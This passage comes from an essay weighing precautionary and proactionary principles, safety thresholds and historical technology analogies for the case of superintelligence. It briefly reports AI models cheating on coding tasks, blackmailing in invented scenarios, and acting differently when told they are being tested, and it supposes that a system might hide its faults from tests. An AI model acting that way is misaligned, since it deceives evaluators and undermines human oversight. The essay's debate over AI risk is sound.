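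The number probably did not come from a calculation. Kent found no probability in the physicists' report on the question, nor any result from which one could be derived. When the figure resurfaced in 1975, Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and wrote that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", as quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Kent asked him again in 2000, through an intermediary, and Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". But Compton never corrected Buck's article, and Kent infers that Compton probably did give the figure and thought a risk of that size was close to the borderline of what was acceptable.

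The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligence. His own estimate is 90%, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. The name is unfortunate, since Compton's number may never have been calculated. Physicists also understood nitrogen nuclei well enough for Bethe to rule out an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere, but nobody has a theory of superintelligence good enough to rule out losing control of it.

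### Kent's objection to loose limits

Kent took up the Compton story because he thought physicists were still setting such limits carelessly. In 1999 scientists were preparing to smash gold nuclei together at a new collider at Brookhaven, in New York State. Some people feared that the collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a speck of hypothetical matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists gave theoretical reasons to think this could not happen. They also argued from experience, noting for example that cosmic rays had been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it.

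One group used observations of exploding stars to put the risk over the collider's ten-year life below one in 50 million, which it called "safe and stringent". Kent multiplied that limit by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that no government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 members of the public, so the figure alone could not justify going ahead. The other group had described a limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew that language after Kent objected. Its revised figure, on the most cautious assumptions, was one in 100,000, which still allowed 60,000 expected deaths.

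Kent stressed that these figures were upper bounds, and the real risk may well have been zero. He did not judge whether the theoretical arguments were enough by themselves. In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he had warned that even a one-in-a-million chance of error in the reasoning is "far from negligible" when the subject is global catastrophe.

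Kent then derived a limit from rules that people already accepted. British guidelines for nuclear waste required operators to keep reducing the risk of an accident that might kill about five people until it was below one in a million a year. Lowering that limit in proportion to the number of deaths gives about one in 10¹⁵ a year for a risk to six billion people. Counting his 10¹⁷ future lives makes the limit ten million times stricter, or about one in 10²² a year.

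Critics told Kent that such limits were "impossibly Utopian" and would halt progress. He replied that more research and a cautious series of preliminary experiments could almost certainly have lowered the upper bounds on the collider's risk a great deal. Stricter limits might still rule out some interesting experiments, but he thought scientists should accept that rather than use risk analysis to justify decisions they had already made. He conceded that people would have to reconsider a policy if it proved impossible to apply consistently.

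Kent took most seriously the objection that his limits ignored benefits. He thought it only partly fair for the collider, because people who would refuse to let it kill 120 bystanders have already taken its benefits into account. The objection is stronger for AI. Kent's one in 10¹⁵ and Bostrom's 97% both come from multiplying probabilities by lives, but Kent was comparing extinction with a handful of deaths from nuclear waste, and Bostrom with the eventual death of everyone now alive.

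### Why the probability decides most verdicts

Estimates of the danger differ at least as widely as these limits do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a 2023 survey in which AI researchers put the chance of human extinction from AI within a century at 14.4% on average, with individual answers ranging from practically zero to near certainty. It lists Yudkowsky at more than 95% and Yampolskiy at 99.9%.

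People who agree on the arithmetic can still reach opposite conclusions about a year's delay if their estimates of the risk differ. Based on lives alone, the delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.73 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 0.5% should therefore not wait on those grounds, since even removing all of it would fall short. At 14.4%, the delay is justified if a year of safety work removes about a twentieth of the risk. At 95%, removing a hundredth is more than enough.

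People who want to stop building AI do not always set the lowest limit on risk. Yudkowsky's limit, a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, is far looser than the 4.9% limit in Jones's model with a gamma of 2. He wants a halt because he thinks the actual risk is far above both.

The choice of formula matters most for people whose risk estimates are in the middle. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should refuse to build if AI brings only faster growth and gamma is 2, but should build if AI also halves the death rate. Counting future generations can change the answer for almost anyone who thinks waiting would help.

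Better surveys would not settle the argument. Some respondents use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include a future in which people survive but permanently lose control. More importantly, the rule for delay depends on how fast the risk would fall, which can't be inferred from an estimate of today's risk. Two people who both put the risk at 20% will disagree about a pause if one expects a year of research to lower it by four percentage points and the other expects a tenth of a point. Yudkowsky and Marks disagree in much the same way about how much developers can learn from weaker systems. Anyone who thinks no such estimate can be trusted needs a rule for acting without probabilities.

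## Would such a standard have forbidden every past technology?

The simplest rule for acting without probabilities is that nobody may use a technology until someone has shown it to be safe. Critics reply that this rule would have stopped almost everything people now rely on. Their argument is a reductio ad absurdum, which assumes a rule and then derives something absurd from it:

1. Suppose nobody may use a technology until someone has shown it to be safe.
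2. Nobody could have shown that vaccination, anaesthesia, electricity or flight was safe before people used it.
3. So the rule would have forbidden all four.
4. Forbidding them would have been a terrible mistake.
5. So the rule is wrong.

The critic's argument for building advanced AI has the same form but a weaker premise, because people dispute whether anyone should build superintelligence, while hardly anyone wants to go back to surgery without anaesthetics.

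In 2003 the British magazine Spiked asked scientists which past advances a precautionary rule would have prevented. In *More sorry than safe*, O'Neill (2004) interviewed the pathologist Colin Berry, who said that people who accept no added risk are "saying no to all new technologies". His best example is blood transfusion. Doctors knew about some blood groups when they began giving transfusions, and learned about others only when patients reacted badly. If people can get the evidence only by using a technology, a rule that requires the evidence first will always forbid it.

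In *Perils part 3, The Tyranny of Safety* (2010), the philosopher Max More considered more than 20 advances, including aspirin, X-rays, railways, knives and the periodic table, which has helped people make explosives. He thought the rule would have blocked them all, though he also said some restrictions are justified. Capitalism Magazine's *The Coward’s Epistemology* (2026) describes the years from about 1870 to 1960 as a ninety-year experiment in building things without first proving that nothing would go wrong.

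Others apply the argument to AI. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, comparing worry about the alignment of superhuman AI to worry about "turbojet engine safety in 1920". He expected people to make AI safe by gradual refinement, as they had with cars and aeroplanes. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the same argument in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, using cars, planes and electricity as examples. The three run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI.

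### Trials, and the inventions missing from the list

The argument that such a standard would have forbidden every past technology depends on what counts as use. Since 1938, American drug companies have had to show regulators that a new drug is safe before selling it. Congress passed that law in the middle of the supposed ninety-year experiment, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. Penicillin still reached the shops, and companies could comply because the law let them try a drug on a small number of people first.

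A rule that forbade even small trials would be much worse than one that required them before sale. Peterson (2007), in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, argues that precaution, taken strictly, would prohibit most clinical trials. He begins with a 2006 London trial that left six healthy volunteers critically ill. That trial harmed only people who had agreed to take part. Peterson's argument therefore refutes a ban on trying anything new, but not a requirement to test things on a small scale before selling them. AI developers could meet that requirement if they could keep every trial small. Yudkowsky claims that nobody can do that with the first superintelligence.

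The critics' lists also consist almost entirely of successes. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because she thought the evidence of its safety was inadequate. Doctors elsewhere were already prescribing it, and more than 10,000 babies were born with severe defects, very few of them in the United States. Scientists warned in the 1920s that leaded petrol would poison people, but companies still sold it for most of the century.

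Critics could fairly answer that the successes matter more, since vaccination has saved far more people than thalidomide harmed. But if the same rule would have been wrong for anaesthetics and right for thalidomide, different technologies probably need different standards.

### A standard that rises with the worst case

Most people who want a very high safety standard for AI do not want it for household appliances. Like the German judges in the Kalkar case, they think the standard should rise with the severity of the worst possible outcome. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to found modern AI, was talking about his children's future when he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that "even a 1% chance" of something going "really, really bad" was unacceptable to him. He would presumably accept a 1% chance of an appliance breaking.

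Civil aviation already has a standard of this kind. The target of at most one fault per billion flying hours applies only to faults that could bring an airliner down. Under American guidance, a fault that would injure some passengers may happen up to once in 100,000 flying hours, and one that would kill a few may happen up to once in ten million hours.

A standard's strictness should depend partly on how many people one failure could harm, whether society could recover from it, whether people could learn from accidents, and whether bystanders could avoid the risk.

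| Technology | Worst single failure | Could society recover? | Could people learn from accidents? | Could bystanders avoid the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia, 1840s | One patient | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vaccination | Thousands, from a bad batch | Yes | Yes | Mostly, unless it was compulsory |
| Electric power, 1880s | A building or a street | Yes | Yes | Not entirely |
| Aeroplanes, 1908 | The people aboard and a few below | Yes | Yes | Almost always |
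| Fossil fuels | A city, but the total harm is worldwide | Not fully for centuries | Yes for smoke, slowly for warming | No |
| Nuclear power | Thousands of people and a region | Mostly, over decades | Yes | No |
| Misaligned superintelligence, if Yudkowsky is right | Everyone | No | No | No |

Anaesthesia is the easiest case. In 1848 a 15-year-old English girl, Hannah Greener, died after a doctor gave her chloroform to remove a toenail. The physician John Snow studied deaths like hers, concluded that patients were breathing too strong a dose of the vapour, and designed inhalers to control the dose. Each mistake harmed one person, whose alternative was surgery while awake.

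Vaccination is less clear-cut. Before Edward Jenner's cowpox vaccine of 1796, doctors protected people by scratching material from smallpox sores into their skin. This killed perhaps one or two patients in a hundred, while smallpox caught in the ordinary way could kill 30. But the patients could also infect their neighbours, who had not agreed to the risk, and start an epidemic. Britain banned the older method in 1840, once it had a vaccine that did not spread smallpox.

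More's account of the polio vaccine is wrong, and correcting it helps his opponents. He writes that Jonas Salk's vaccine was a live culture with a 5% risk of causing the disease, but Salk used killed virus. In 1955 one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, failed to kill the virus in some batches, which left about 200 people with paralysis and killed ten. Officials were able to withdraw the company's vaccine within weeks of its launch and tighten the testing because the harm appeared quickly and they could trace it to one factory.

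The four questions also show when caution goes too far. In 1999 the maker of RotaShield withdrew the vaccine because it seemed to cause a bowel obstruction in some infants. More says the virus it protected against killed 600,000 children a year, and he cites an estimate of one extra obstruction per 32,000 infants. At that rate, vaccinating all of the roughly 130 million babies born each year would have caused about 4,000 obstructions, many of them treatable. The failure was small and visible, so a standard based on the worst case would have let poor countries keep the vaccine.

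### Early aviation

On 17 September 1908 Orville Wright took an army officer, Thomas Selfridge, for a flight near Washington. A propeller split and cut a wire to the tail, and the aeroplane fell. Selfridge became the first passenger to die in an aeroplane crash. Nobody in 1908 could have shown that flying was safe, and a rule requiring such proof would have grounded the Wrights.

An early aeroplane crash could kill only the couple of people aboard and perhaps a spectator. People who stayed away from the airfield were in almost no danger. Engineers could examine the wreckage, and if aeroplanes had proved hopeless, the world could have given them up without lasting damage. Each of these facts supports a loose safety standard for early aeroplanes.

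Later aircraft needed a stricter safety standard than early ones. In 1977, 583 people died when two jumbo jets collided on a runway in Tenerife. By then governments had been licensing pilots and certifying aircraft for decades, so the standard had risen as the worst possible accident became deadlier.

Engineers also learned from accidents what their tests had missed. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners in passenger service, broke up over the Mediterranean within three months of each other. The maker had tested a section of the cabin for metal fatigue, but only after putting that section under high pressure, which had strengthened the metal. Investigators recovered wreckage from the sea, put another Comet in a tank of water, and raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin until it split. They could correct the misleading test because the crashes left evidence and there were people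 alive to collect it.

Even with so much to learn from, progress took decades. The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak writes in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* that commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, and that it took 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre about a hundredfold. That is a fall of roughly 9% a year (100^(−1/50) ≈ 0.91). Doing the same in ten years would have required a fall of about 37% a year.

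Barak doubts that AI developers have 50 years. He compares the pace of AI to going from bicycles to spaceships in a decade. Developers also lack a simple measure such as whether the plane landed safely, because a general-purpose system can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can. Still, he thinks humanity can survive a misaligned superintelligence, and points out that it has so far lived with a nuclear-armed North Korea. If he is right, superintelligence belongs nearer to nuclear power than to the last row of the table.

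LeCun compares AI to the turbojet and asserts without argument that getting AI slightly wrong "may hurt some people" but "will not wipe out humanity". If he is right, people should refine AI as they go, as they did with the turbojet. But the turbojet's history cannot show that he is right, because no engine could have wiped out humanity. LeCun also thought it pointless to discuss safety before anyone had a credible design. That argument is weaker now that developers have agents that carry out long tasks and sometimes cheat at them.

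Yudkowsky and Nate Soares repeated the argument about the first critical try in a 2025 book. Barnett and colleagues reply that no sharp line separates the systems developers can safely practise on from the ones that could kill everyone. They say that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world, and that AI systems will pass through a similar middle stage, when they can resist control in some circumstances but not others. They argue that people can use that period to notice and correct problems.

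That is a real possibility, and it would make AI more like aviation. But it requires failures in the middle stage to be visible, survivable and similar to later ones. Investigators could find the cracks in the Comet airliner by testing it. An AI system that recognises tests might conceal its faults, in which case developers would learn less from a long middle stage than its length suggests.

### Fossil fuels and nuclear power

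A standard based on the worst single failure fits fossil fuels poorly, because most of their harm comes from millions of fires that each do very little damage. Some single failures were terrible, such as the coal smoke that settled over London in December 1952 and killed at least 4,000 people. Parliament passed a clean air law four years later. But estimates of the deaths from breathing fossil fuel pollution range from about one million to more than eight million a year, and the carbon dioxide will keep warming the planet for centuries.

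A standard based on one failure at a time would have approved nearly all of those fires. Supporters of the worst-case reply therefore have to count accumulated harm as well. They also have to say whether people in 1800 should have refused to burn coal, and it is hard to believe they should have. More points out in another essay in the same series that people needed fossil fuels to become rich enough to develop cleaner energy, and More (2010) notes that coal, oil and gas burn more cleanly than wood. In 1896 the chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that burning coal would warm the Earth, and he expected people to enjoy the warmer climate.

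The harm came slowly enough for people to change course, but decades passed between the first clear warnings and serious action. By then whole economies depended on the fuel. Having time to correct a mistake is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Companies and governments could come to depend on AI in the same way.

Nuclear power is a difficult case for the opposite reason. An accident can affect a whole region, and bystanders cannot avoid the fallout. After the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986, the Soviet authorities and their successors moved more than 300,000 people away, and the World Health Organization has estimated that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people could eventually die from the radiation. Applying the four questions leads to strict rules for reactors, but where such rules kept reactors from being built, people often burned coal instead.

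The research site Our World in Data puts deaths from accidents and air pollution at about 25 per terawatt-hour of electricity from coal, 18 from oil, 3 from gas and 0.03 from nuclear power. A terawatt-hour is roughly what 150,000 Europeans use in a year. The nuclear figure includes Chernobyl and the 2011 Fukushima accident. Even with a higher estimate of Chernobyl's toll, coal would remain several hundred times deadlier per unit of electricity. Coal plants generate about 10,000 terawatt-hours a year worldwide, so at this rate they cause about 250,000 deaths a year. Nuclear plants would need to have about 60 disasters a year, each killing 4,000 people, to match that toll.

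In 2013 Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen calculated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths since 1971 by replacing fossil fuels. Freethink's *Technophobia has a body count* credits this to American reactors, but the figure is global. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's decision to close its reactors after Fukushima led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from coal smoke.

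The number of deaths caused by safety rules is harder to estimate. American regulators added many requirements after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, which made reactors more expensive. But orders for new reactors had already collapsed, as electricity demand grew more slowly than expected and borrowing costs rose. Germany closed working reactors for political reasons, not because they had failed a test.

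Even so, the critics are right that a strict standard for one technology can push people towards a worse one. The mistake with nuclear power was to judge reactors by their worst case while hardly judging coal at all. Berry saw some passengers switch to driving after a rail crash at Hatfield killed four people in 2000, although by his figures the death rate per mile was about 12 times higher on the road. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), which compares climate policy with AI, calls such side effects "countervailing harms".

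For AI, the question is what people would use if nobody built superintelligence. They would still have today's models, doctors and laboratories, and would still suffer the diseases and accidents that these have not yet overcome. Those harms are real, but they have long been recorded and do not threaten to end the species. Coal would be a closer comparison if the alternative to careful developers were careless ones.

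### Raising children without a security mindset

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, made a related objection in 2023 to Yudkowsky's view that AI developers should think like computer security experts. He argued that most human activities don't work that way. He asked readers to imagine a parenting manual that promised to provably give children the exact goals their parents intended. Nobody would want to be raised by it, and most children turn out decently without it.

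His main reason is that security experts face opponents who adapt. If a defence stops 99% of attacks, attackers study it and switch to the other 1%, so it soon stops almost nothing. Nobody is plotting against a training method, so one that produces a well-behaved AI 99 times in 100 should go on doing so. Machine learning is also more forgiving than rocketry. Doubling the size of a rocket's fuel tank at random will probably blow up the rocket, but developers often double the size of a neural network and get a better one.

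A reader replied that parents do use something like a security mindset when they lock the medicine cabinet, because a toddler will search the whole room. Training also involves a search, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, including ways of cheating the developers missed, even when no one intends harm.

Parenting also does well on all four questions. A child who grows up badly can usually harm only a few people, others can intervene, and parents learn from one another's mistakes, so families can manage without proof. Pope's 99% would be excellent for children, but its value for very powerful AI depends on what the remaining 1% could do. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 69 separately trained systems turns out badly is slightly over 50%. That may be acceptable if the others can contain it, but not if one failure is enough to kill everyone.

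Aviation has faced both accidents and attackers. Learning from accidents made crashes rare, but it did not stop the hijackers who killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001 using aircraft that were working properly. Pope accepts that a misaligned superintelligence would also be an adversary, but argues that this possibility doesn't make today's research adversarial, and that developers should aim never to create such a system. Yudkowsky shares that aim but thinks it is far harder to achieve.

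### When a worst case is more than imagined

Critics reply that if the worst case alone sets the standard, anyone who can imagine a bad enough outcome can block anything. According to More, early critics of the railways warned that passengers would die at speeds above 30 miles an hour. Prospect's *Over-precautionary tales* (2002) argues that on such reasoning hardly any action could be justified.

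Barnett and colleagues call the case for doom unfalsifiable and give the example of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. She might be planning to poison everyone, but without some evidence the idea is implausible. The comparison is partly sound, but people have long experience of coworkers and cookies and no comparable experience of systems more capable than themselves.

Plausible reasoning is not enough either. In the 1980s doctors advised parents to lay babies on their side or front, by analogy with unconscious patients, who can choke when lying on their backs. Berry says the advice cost lives. Later studies that compared actual babies found that sleeping on the back was safer. After the advice changed, British cot deaths fell from about 1,300 or 1,400 a year to 300 or 400, according to Guldberg's *Taking the debate to Europe* (2004).

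Warnings that have reached regulators have a better record than critics suggest. The European Environment Agency's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* draws on a review of 88 cases that people had called false alarms, which found only four that clearly were. Scientists had not yet settled many of the other cases, and purely imaginary dangers seldom reach a regulator, so the review doesn't show that 95% of warnings come true.

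Physicists could check their fears about the atomic bomb with a calculation, and their fears about the collider against the long record of cosmic rays hitting the Moon. Nobody has either kind of check for superintelligence. But the lack of a disproof is not evidence of danger, so people who fear the worst case also need positive evidence.

Barnett and colleagues propose a fair test. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about weaker systems, not for a demonstration of a hostile superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares offer examples, such as models that blackmail people in invented scenarios or cheat on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues answer that such behaviour is rare and looks human rather than alien. That is a good objection to a theory about alien motives, but a weaker objection to the worst case, since human motives would also be dangerous in a system that nobody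 could stop.

The evidence would be stronger if there were a chain of smaller steps, each seen in real systems, that got worse as the systems became more capable. The record so far is mixed. In peralice's experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less than the version before it. But it responded far more to being told that it was in a test, so its good behaviour in tests was a worse guide to what it would do elsewhere.

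The same kind of evidence could also count against the worst case. If each new generation of models cheated less, and behaved the same whether or not it could recognise a test, people who fear a misaligned superintelligence should become less worried. Anyone who stayed just as worried after such results would give critics good reason to say the danger is imagined.

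## Precautionary and proactionary principles

A precautionary principle is a rule for how much evidence of danger is enough to justify acting before the evidence is complete. The many versions of the principle lead to different conclusions about AI. The philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts in each: a harm to guard against, a level of knowledge about whether some activity will cause it, and a remedy. Turner and Hartzell's *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004) uses his analysis and objects that most versions leave all three parts vague.

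### The weak, strong and catastrophe versions

Governments adopted the weak version of the precautionary principle as Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where a threat is serious or irreversible, they may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage. A measure is cost-effective if nothing cheaper would do the same job, so a government can adopt such a measure without first showing that its benefits exceed its costs.

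Applied to AI, Principle 15 only rules out skipping precautions on the grounds that nobody has proved the models dangerous. A company could, without violating the principle, skip them because its rivals would build the same models anyway. Turner and Hartzell point out that people who ignore a risk comply perfectly, so long as they don't give uncertainty as their reason.

The strong version of the precautionary principle comes from the *Wingspread Statement*, the conclusions of a 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network convened the meeting and published the statement. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, not just serious or irreversible ones. The person who proposes an activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof",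 and everyone has to consider the alternatives, "including no action".

Under the precautionary principle, developers only have to meet some threshold of proof that a product is safe, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. Critics often take the requirement to mean absolute certainty, which the article calls a misconception. The Wingspread participants did not say where the threshold lies. The burden of proof also affects what companies find out, because a company that must show safety before selling a product has a reason to pay for the research, while one that may sell until somebody proves harm has a reason not to look for it.

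A third kind of principle applies only to catastrophes. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built one in 2006 on a decision rule called maximin, which compares options by their worst outcomes and picks the least bad. Maximin is far too timid for everyday use. In the encyclopedia's example, one option pays either 7 or 6 and another pays either 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first, even if the chance of getting only 5 from the second is one in a hundred. Gardiner therefore allows the rule only under four conditions, which he adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls:

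1. Nobody can estimate how likely the outcomes are, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options they reject could have outcomes that they cannot accept.
4. The outcomes are realistic.

Steel's stricter summary of the conditions, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), is that the precaution must be certain to avert the catastrophe and must sacrifice very little. A global halt to AI development would have much more trouble meeting those two requirements.

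### The proactionary principle

Max More, whose list of past advances was meant to discredit precaution, also wrote a replacement for it. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) grew out of an online summit held the year before by his Extropy Institute, a group devoted to extending human abilities. The principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a technology and requires them to count the losses the restriction would cause, such as the deaths of patients waiting for a delayed medicine. The first wording, in the Extropy Institute's *The Proactionary Principle*, already included "opportunities foregone" among these losses.

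More allows restrictions if the possible harm is severe and significantly probable and the restriction is proportionate. He wants regulators to deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones, treat natural and man-made dangers the same way, and set a date for reconsidering each decision. If a technology has mixed effects, he would rather compensate people and repair the damage than ban the technology. In a later lecture, More recommended industry standards, self-regulation and public scorecards, and worried that a global regulator could impose the most restrictive policy on everyone.

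Steve Fuller, a sociologist at the University of Warwick, developed the proactionary principle further in a book with Veronika Lipińska. In the Breakthrough Institute interview *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, he compared the precautionary principle to a doctor's oath to do no harm and the proactionary principle to the saying "No pain, no gain". He sees risk mainly as an opportunity and considers some harm on the way to a better world acceptable or even unavoidable. Max More's version emphasizes individual freedom and markets, while Fuller and Lipińska give the state a larger role in encouraging people to take risks and looking after those who lose.

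Compensation and repair are sensible remedies for a chemical leak but useless against extinction, which leaves nobody to compensate. More partly recognises this. He tells regulators to discount a harm according to how easily people could adapt to it, and to give irreversible harms priority over passing ones. Someone who accepts the 14.4% average from the 2023 survey of AI researchers could therefore use the proactionary principle to argue for restricting AI. But More also puts immediate threats ahead of distant ones and proven threats ahead of hypothetical ones, so his rules conflict when the worst harm is irreversible and nobody has seen it happen.

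### The objection that precaution forbids everything

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts that regulators may act on a small risk without proof, but he rejects the strong version of the precautionary principle because it gives no guidance. Sunstein (2003) argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that every choice creates some risk to health or the environment. A ban on a pesticide, for example, might lead to hunger. If a possible risk is enough to forbid an activity, the principle forbids the activity, regulating it, and everything in between.

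Sunstein thinks that people fail to notice this because they look at only some of the risks. They care more about losing what they have than about missing a possible gain, and they tend to assume that nature is benign. When they focus on one danger, they forget the other effects of a rule against it. Someone who compares superintelligence with a peaceful world without it, and leaves out cancer and pandemics, is making this mistake.

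Manson made a similar objection to a version of the precautionary principle that he called the catastrophe principle, under which the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to require a remedy. He compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might be punished forever. But for all anyone knows, a god might punish people who believe out of caution and reward those who follow the evidence. Likewise, for all anyone knows, stopping AI might doom humanity.

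Defenders of the precautionary principle have several replies to the charge that it contradicts itself, and Steel finds most of them inadequate. One is to require more evidence of danger before the principle applies. This rules out far-fetched dangers, but the principle still contradicts itself whenever the precaution's own dangers meet the new threshold. Another reply is that doing harm is worse than failing to do good. Steel answers that a government that bans something is acting, so it is responsible for the harm the ban does. His point applies more clearly to a government moratorium than to one company that declines to build.

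Steel replies by treating the principle as adjustable. A regulator can make the harm, the required knowledge and the remedy stricter or looser, within two limits. The remedy must be consistent, meaning that the same version of the principle does not also condemn it. It must also be efficient, meaning that it is the least burdensome of the consistent remedies. His example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. If a plausible threat of mass death is enough to justify the war, it is also enough to condemn it, so that version of the principle cannot justify invading.

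He adds a more basic requirement, that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction against serious threats. Critics call this trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty, but it does exclude some methods, such as requiring a cost-benefit calculation before acting. That calculation needs probabilities, so an official who insists on it when nobody has them will wait indefinitely.

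Sunstein himself later accepted precaution against catastrophes that nobody can assign probabilities to. He calls this an Anti-Catastrophe Principle, but he still wants regulators to pick the least costly means.

### Build, build up to a cap, or halt

Suppose a developer cannot show that its next system is safe. It could build the system anyway, build only up to a capability cap, or halt. The table below gives each outcome an invented score. Life with today's models scores 0, a capped system adds 40 points, an uncapped one adds 100, and a global catastrophe subtracts 1,000.

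| Choice | AI is harmless at every level | AI is dangerous only above the cap | AI is dangerous below the cap too | AI is harmless, and a plague comes that only unlimited AI could stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Build up to a cap | 40 | 40 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1,000 |

If only the first two columns are realistic, maximin selects the cap, whose worst result is 40. If the third is realistic too, it selects the halt. Adding the plague illustrates Manson's objection, because every choice then has the same worst result and maximin doesn't favor any of them.

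Some philosophers prefer a rule called minimax regret. It compares how far each choice could fall short of the best available one, and favors the choice whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. This can lead to a different choice than maximin. In an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a lake is dying for unknown reasons, and a chemical might save it but would harm the animals that drink there. Maximin favors leaving the lake alone, because adding the chemical could result in both a dead lake and sick animals, while minimax regret favors adding it, because letting a curable lake die would be the bigger mistake.

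On the AI table, minimax regret agrees with maximin until the plague column is added. It then picks building, which has a largest regret of 1,040, compared with 1,100 for each of the other two options. Neither rule accounts for how unlikely the plague is, so one far-fetched column can change the answer. Most of the work in applying either rule is therefore deciding which columns to include.

The principles themselves lead to these verdicts:

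| Principle | Build | Build up to a cap | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (Rio) | Allowed, but not on the ground that the danger is unproven | Favoured if it is the cheapest way to be safe enough | Favoured if a cap would not be safe enough |
| Strong (Wingspread) | Forbidden | Allowed if the developer can show that the capped system is safe | Allowed, unless its supporters must also prove that halting is safe |
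| Gardiner's, if his conditions hold | Rejected | Chosen if the cap is sure to prevent catastrophe | Chosen if the cap is not |
| Steel's, if the remedy is consistent | Rejected if the threat meets the chosen level of evidence | Preferred if it is enough, because it costs less | Chosen if a cap is not enough |
| Proactionary (More) | Allowed until somebody makes the case for restriction | Allowed if the danger is severe and significantly probable | Allowed only if nothing milder is in proportion |

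Steel's consistency test is the most useful one for AI. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) quotes a version of the principle under which people should phase out or significantly restrict any activity that could cause a catastrophe through a "scientifically plausible mechanism". Building superintelligence arguably qualifies, because the system could be misaligned. But a critic can argue that a halt could also lead to catastrophe, for example by shifting development to less careful developers, as Bostrom feared. If that is plausible too, this version fails the test because it rules out the halt as well as the system, and supporters of a halt need a different version.

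Defenders of precaution could ask for more than plausibility, such as experimental evidence for some of the steps towards catastrophe. For AI, some of this evidence comes from experiments in which models cheat or recognise that they are being tested. Critics would then need comparable evidence that halting is dangerous, and their best is probably the long record of companies and countries continuing with a technology after others gave it up. Steel's test would also rule out enforcing a halt by bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons, because, like the invasion of Iraq, this could start a catastrophic war.

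### Gardiner's conditions, one at a time

Informed people disagree about whether anyone can estimate the likelihood of an AI catastrophe. The wide spread of researchers' estimates suggests that nobody can do it well, but Yudkowsky and the people who put the risk near zero evidently think they can. Anyone with an estimate they trust can use the break-even calculation. But unknown odds may not be the best reason to focus on the worst case. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) instead defends risk-avoidance, giving worse outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are precise. On that view, someone who accepts the 14.4% average could still lean towards the halt.

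The second condition, about caring little for further gains, is the hardest for supporters of a halt to meet. As Jones's and Bostrom's calculations showed, even comfortable people have a great deal to gain from longer lives, and people who are old or ill have little time to wait. The condition is easier to meet if the halt is temporary, because people then give up only the gains from the years they wait rather than all further gains.

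Almost everyone agrees that extinction is unacceptable, so building meets the third condition if extinction is a realistic outcome. A cap meets it only if a capped system might also be catastrophic. The November 2025 draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that it might be, because AI researchers cannot reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities and so might set the limit too high. It concludes that limits should be conservative.

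Steel's stricter wording also requires that the precaution be certain to work. A halt by one company cannot meet that requirement, because a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. The draft therefore calls for worldwide enforcement and warns that even a five-year pause might not be enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also supports a global halt, possibly for decades, but concedes that the political will for one does not yet exist. For now, it mainly asks governments to preserve that option. So maximin might justify a global halt without justifying one by a single developer.

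The fourth condition is that the catastrophe must be realistic. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that this requirement has several names, including "anti-paranoia requirement". During the debate over California's SB 1047, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called the dangers "speculative fiction". But a threat can be plausible without being probable. The philosopher David Resnik suggests judging plausibility by criteria such as precedent, analogy and whether a hypothesis fits what scientists already know. Misaligned AI has some precedent in models that cheat, but no experiment has yet shown how that would lead to a system that could overpower everyone.

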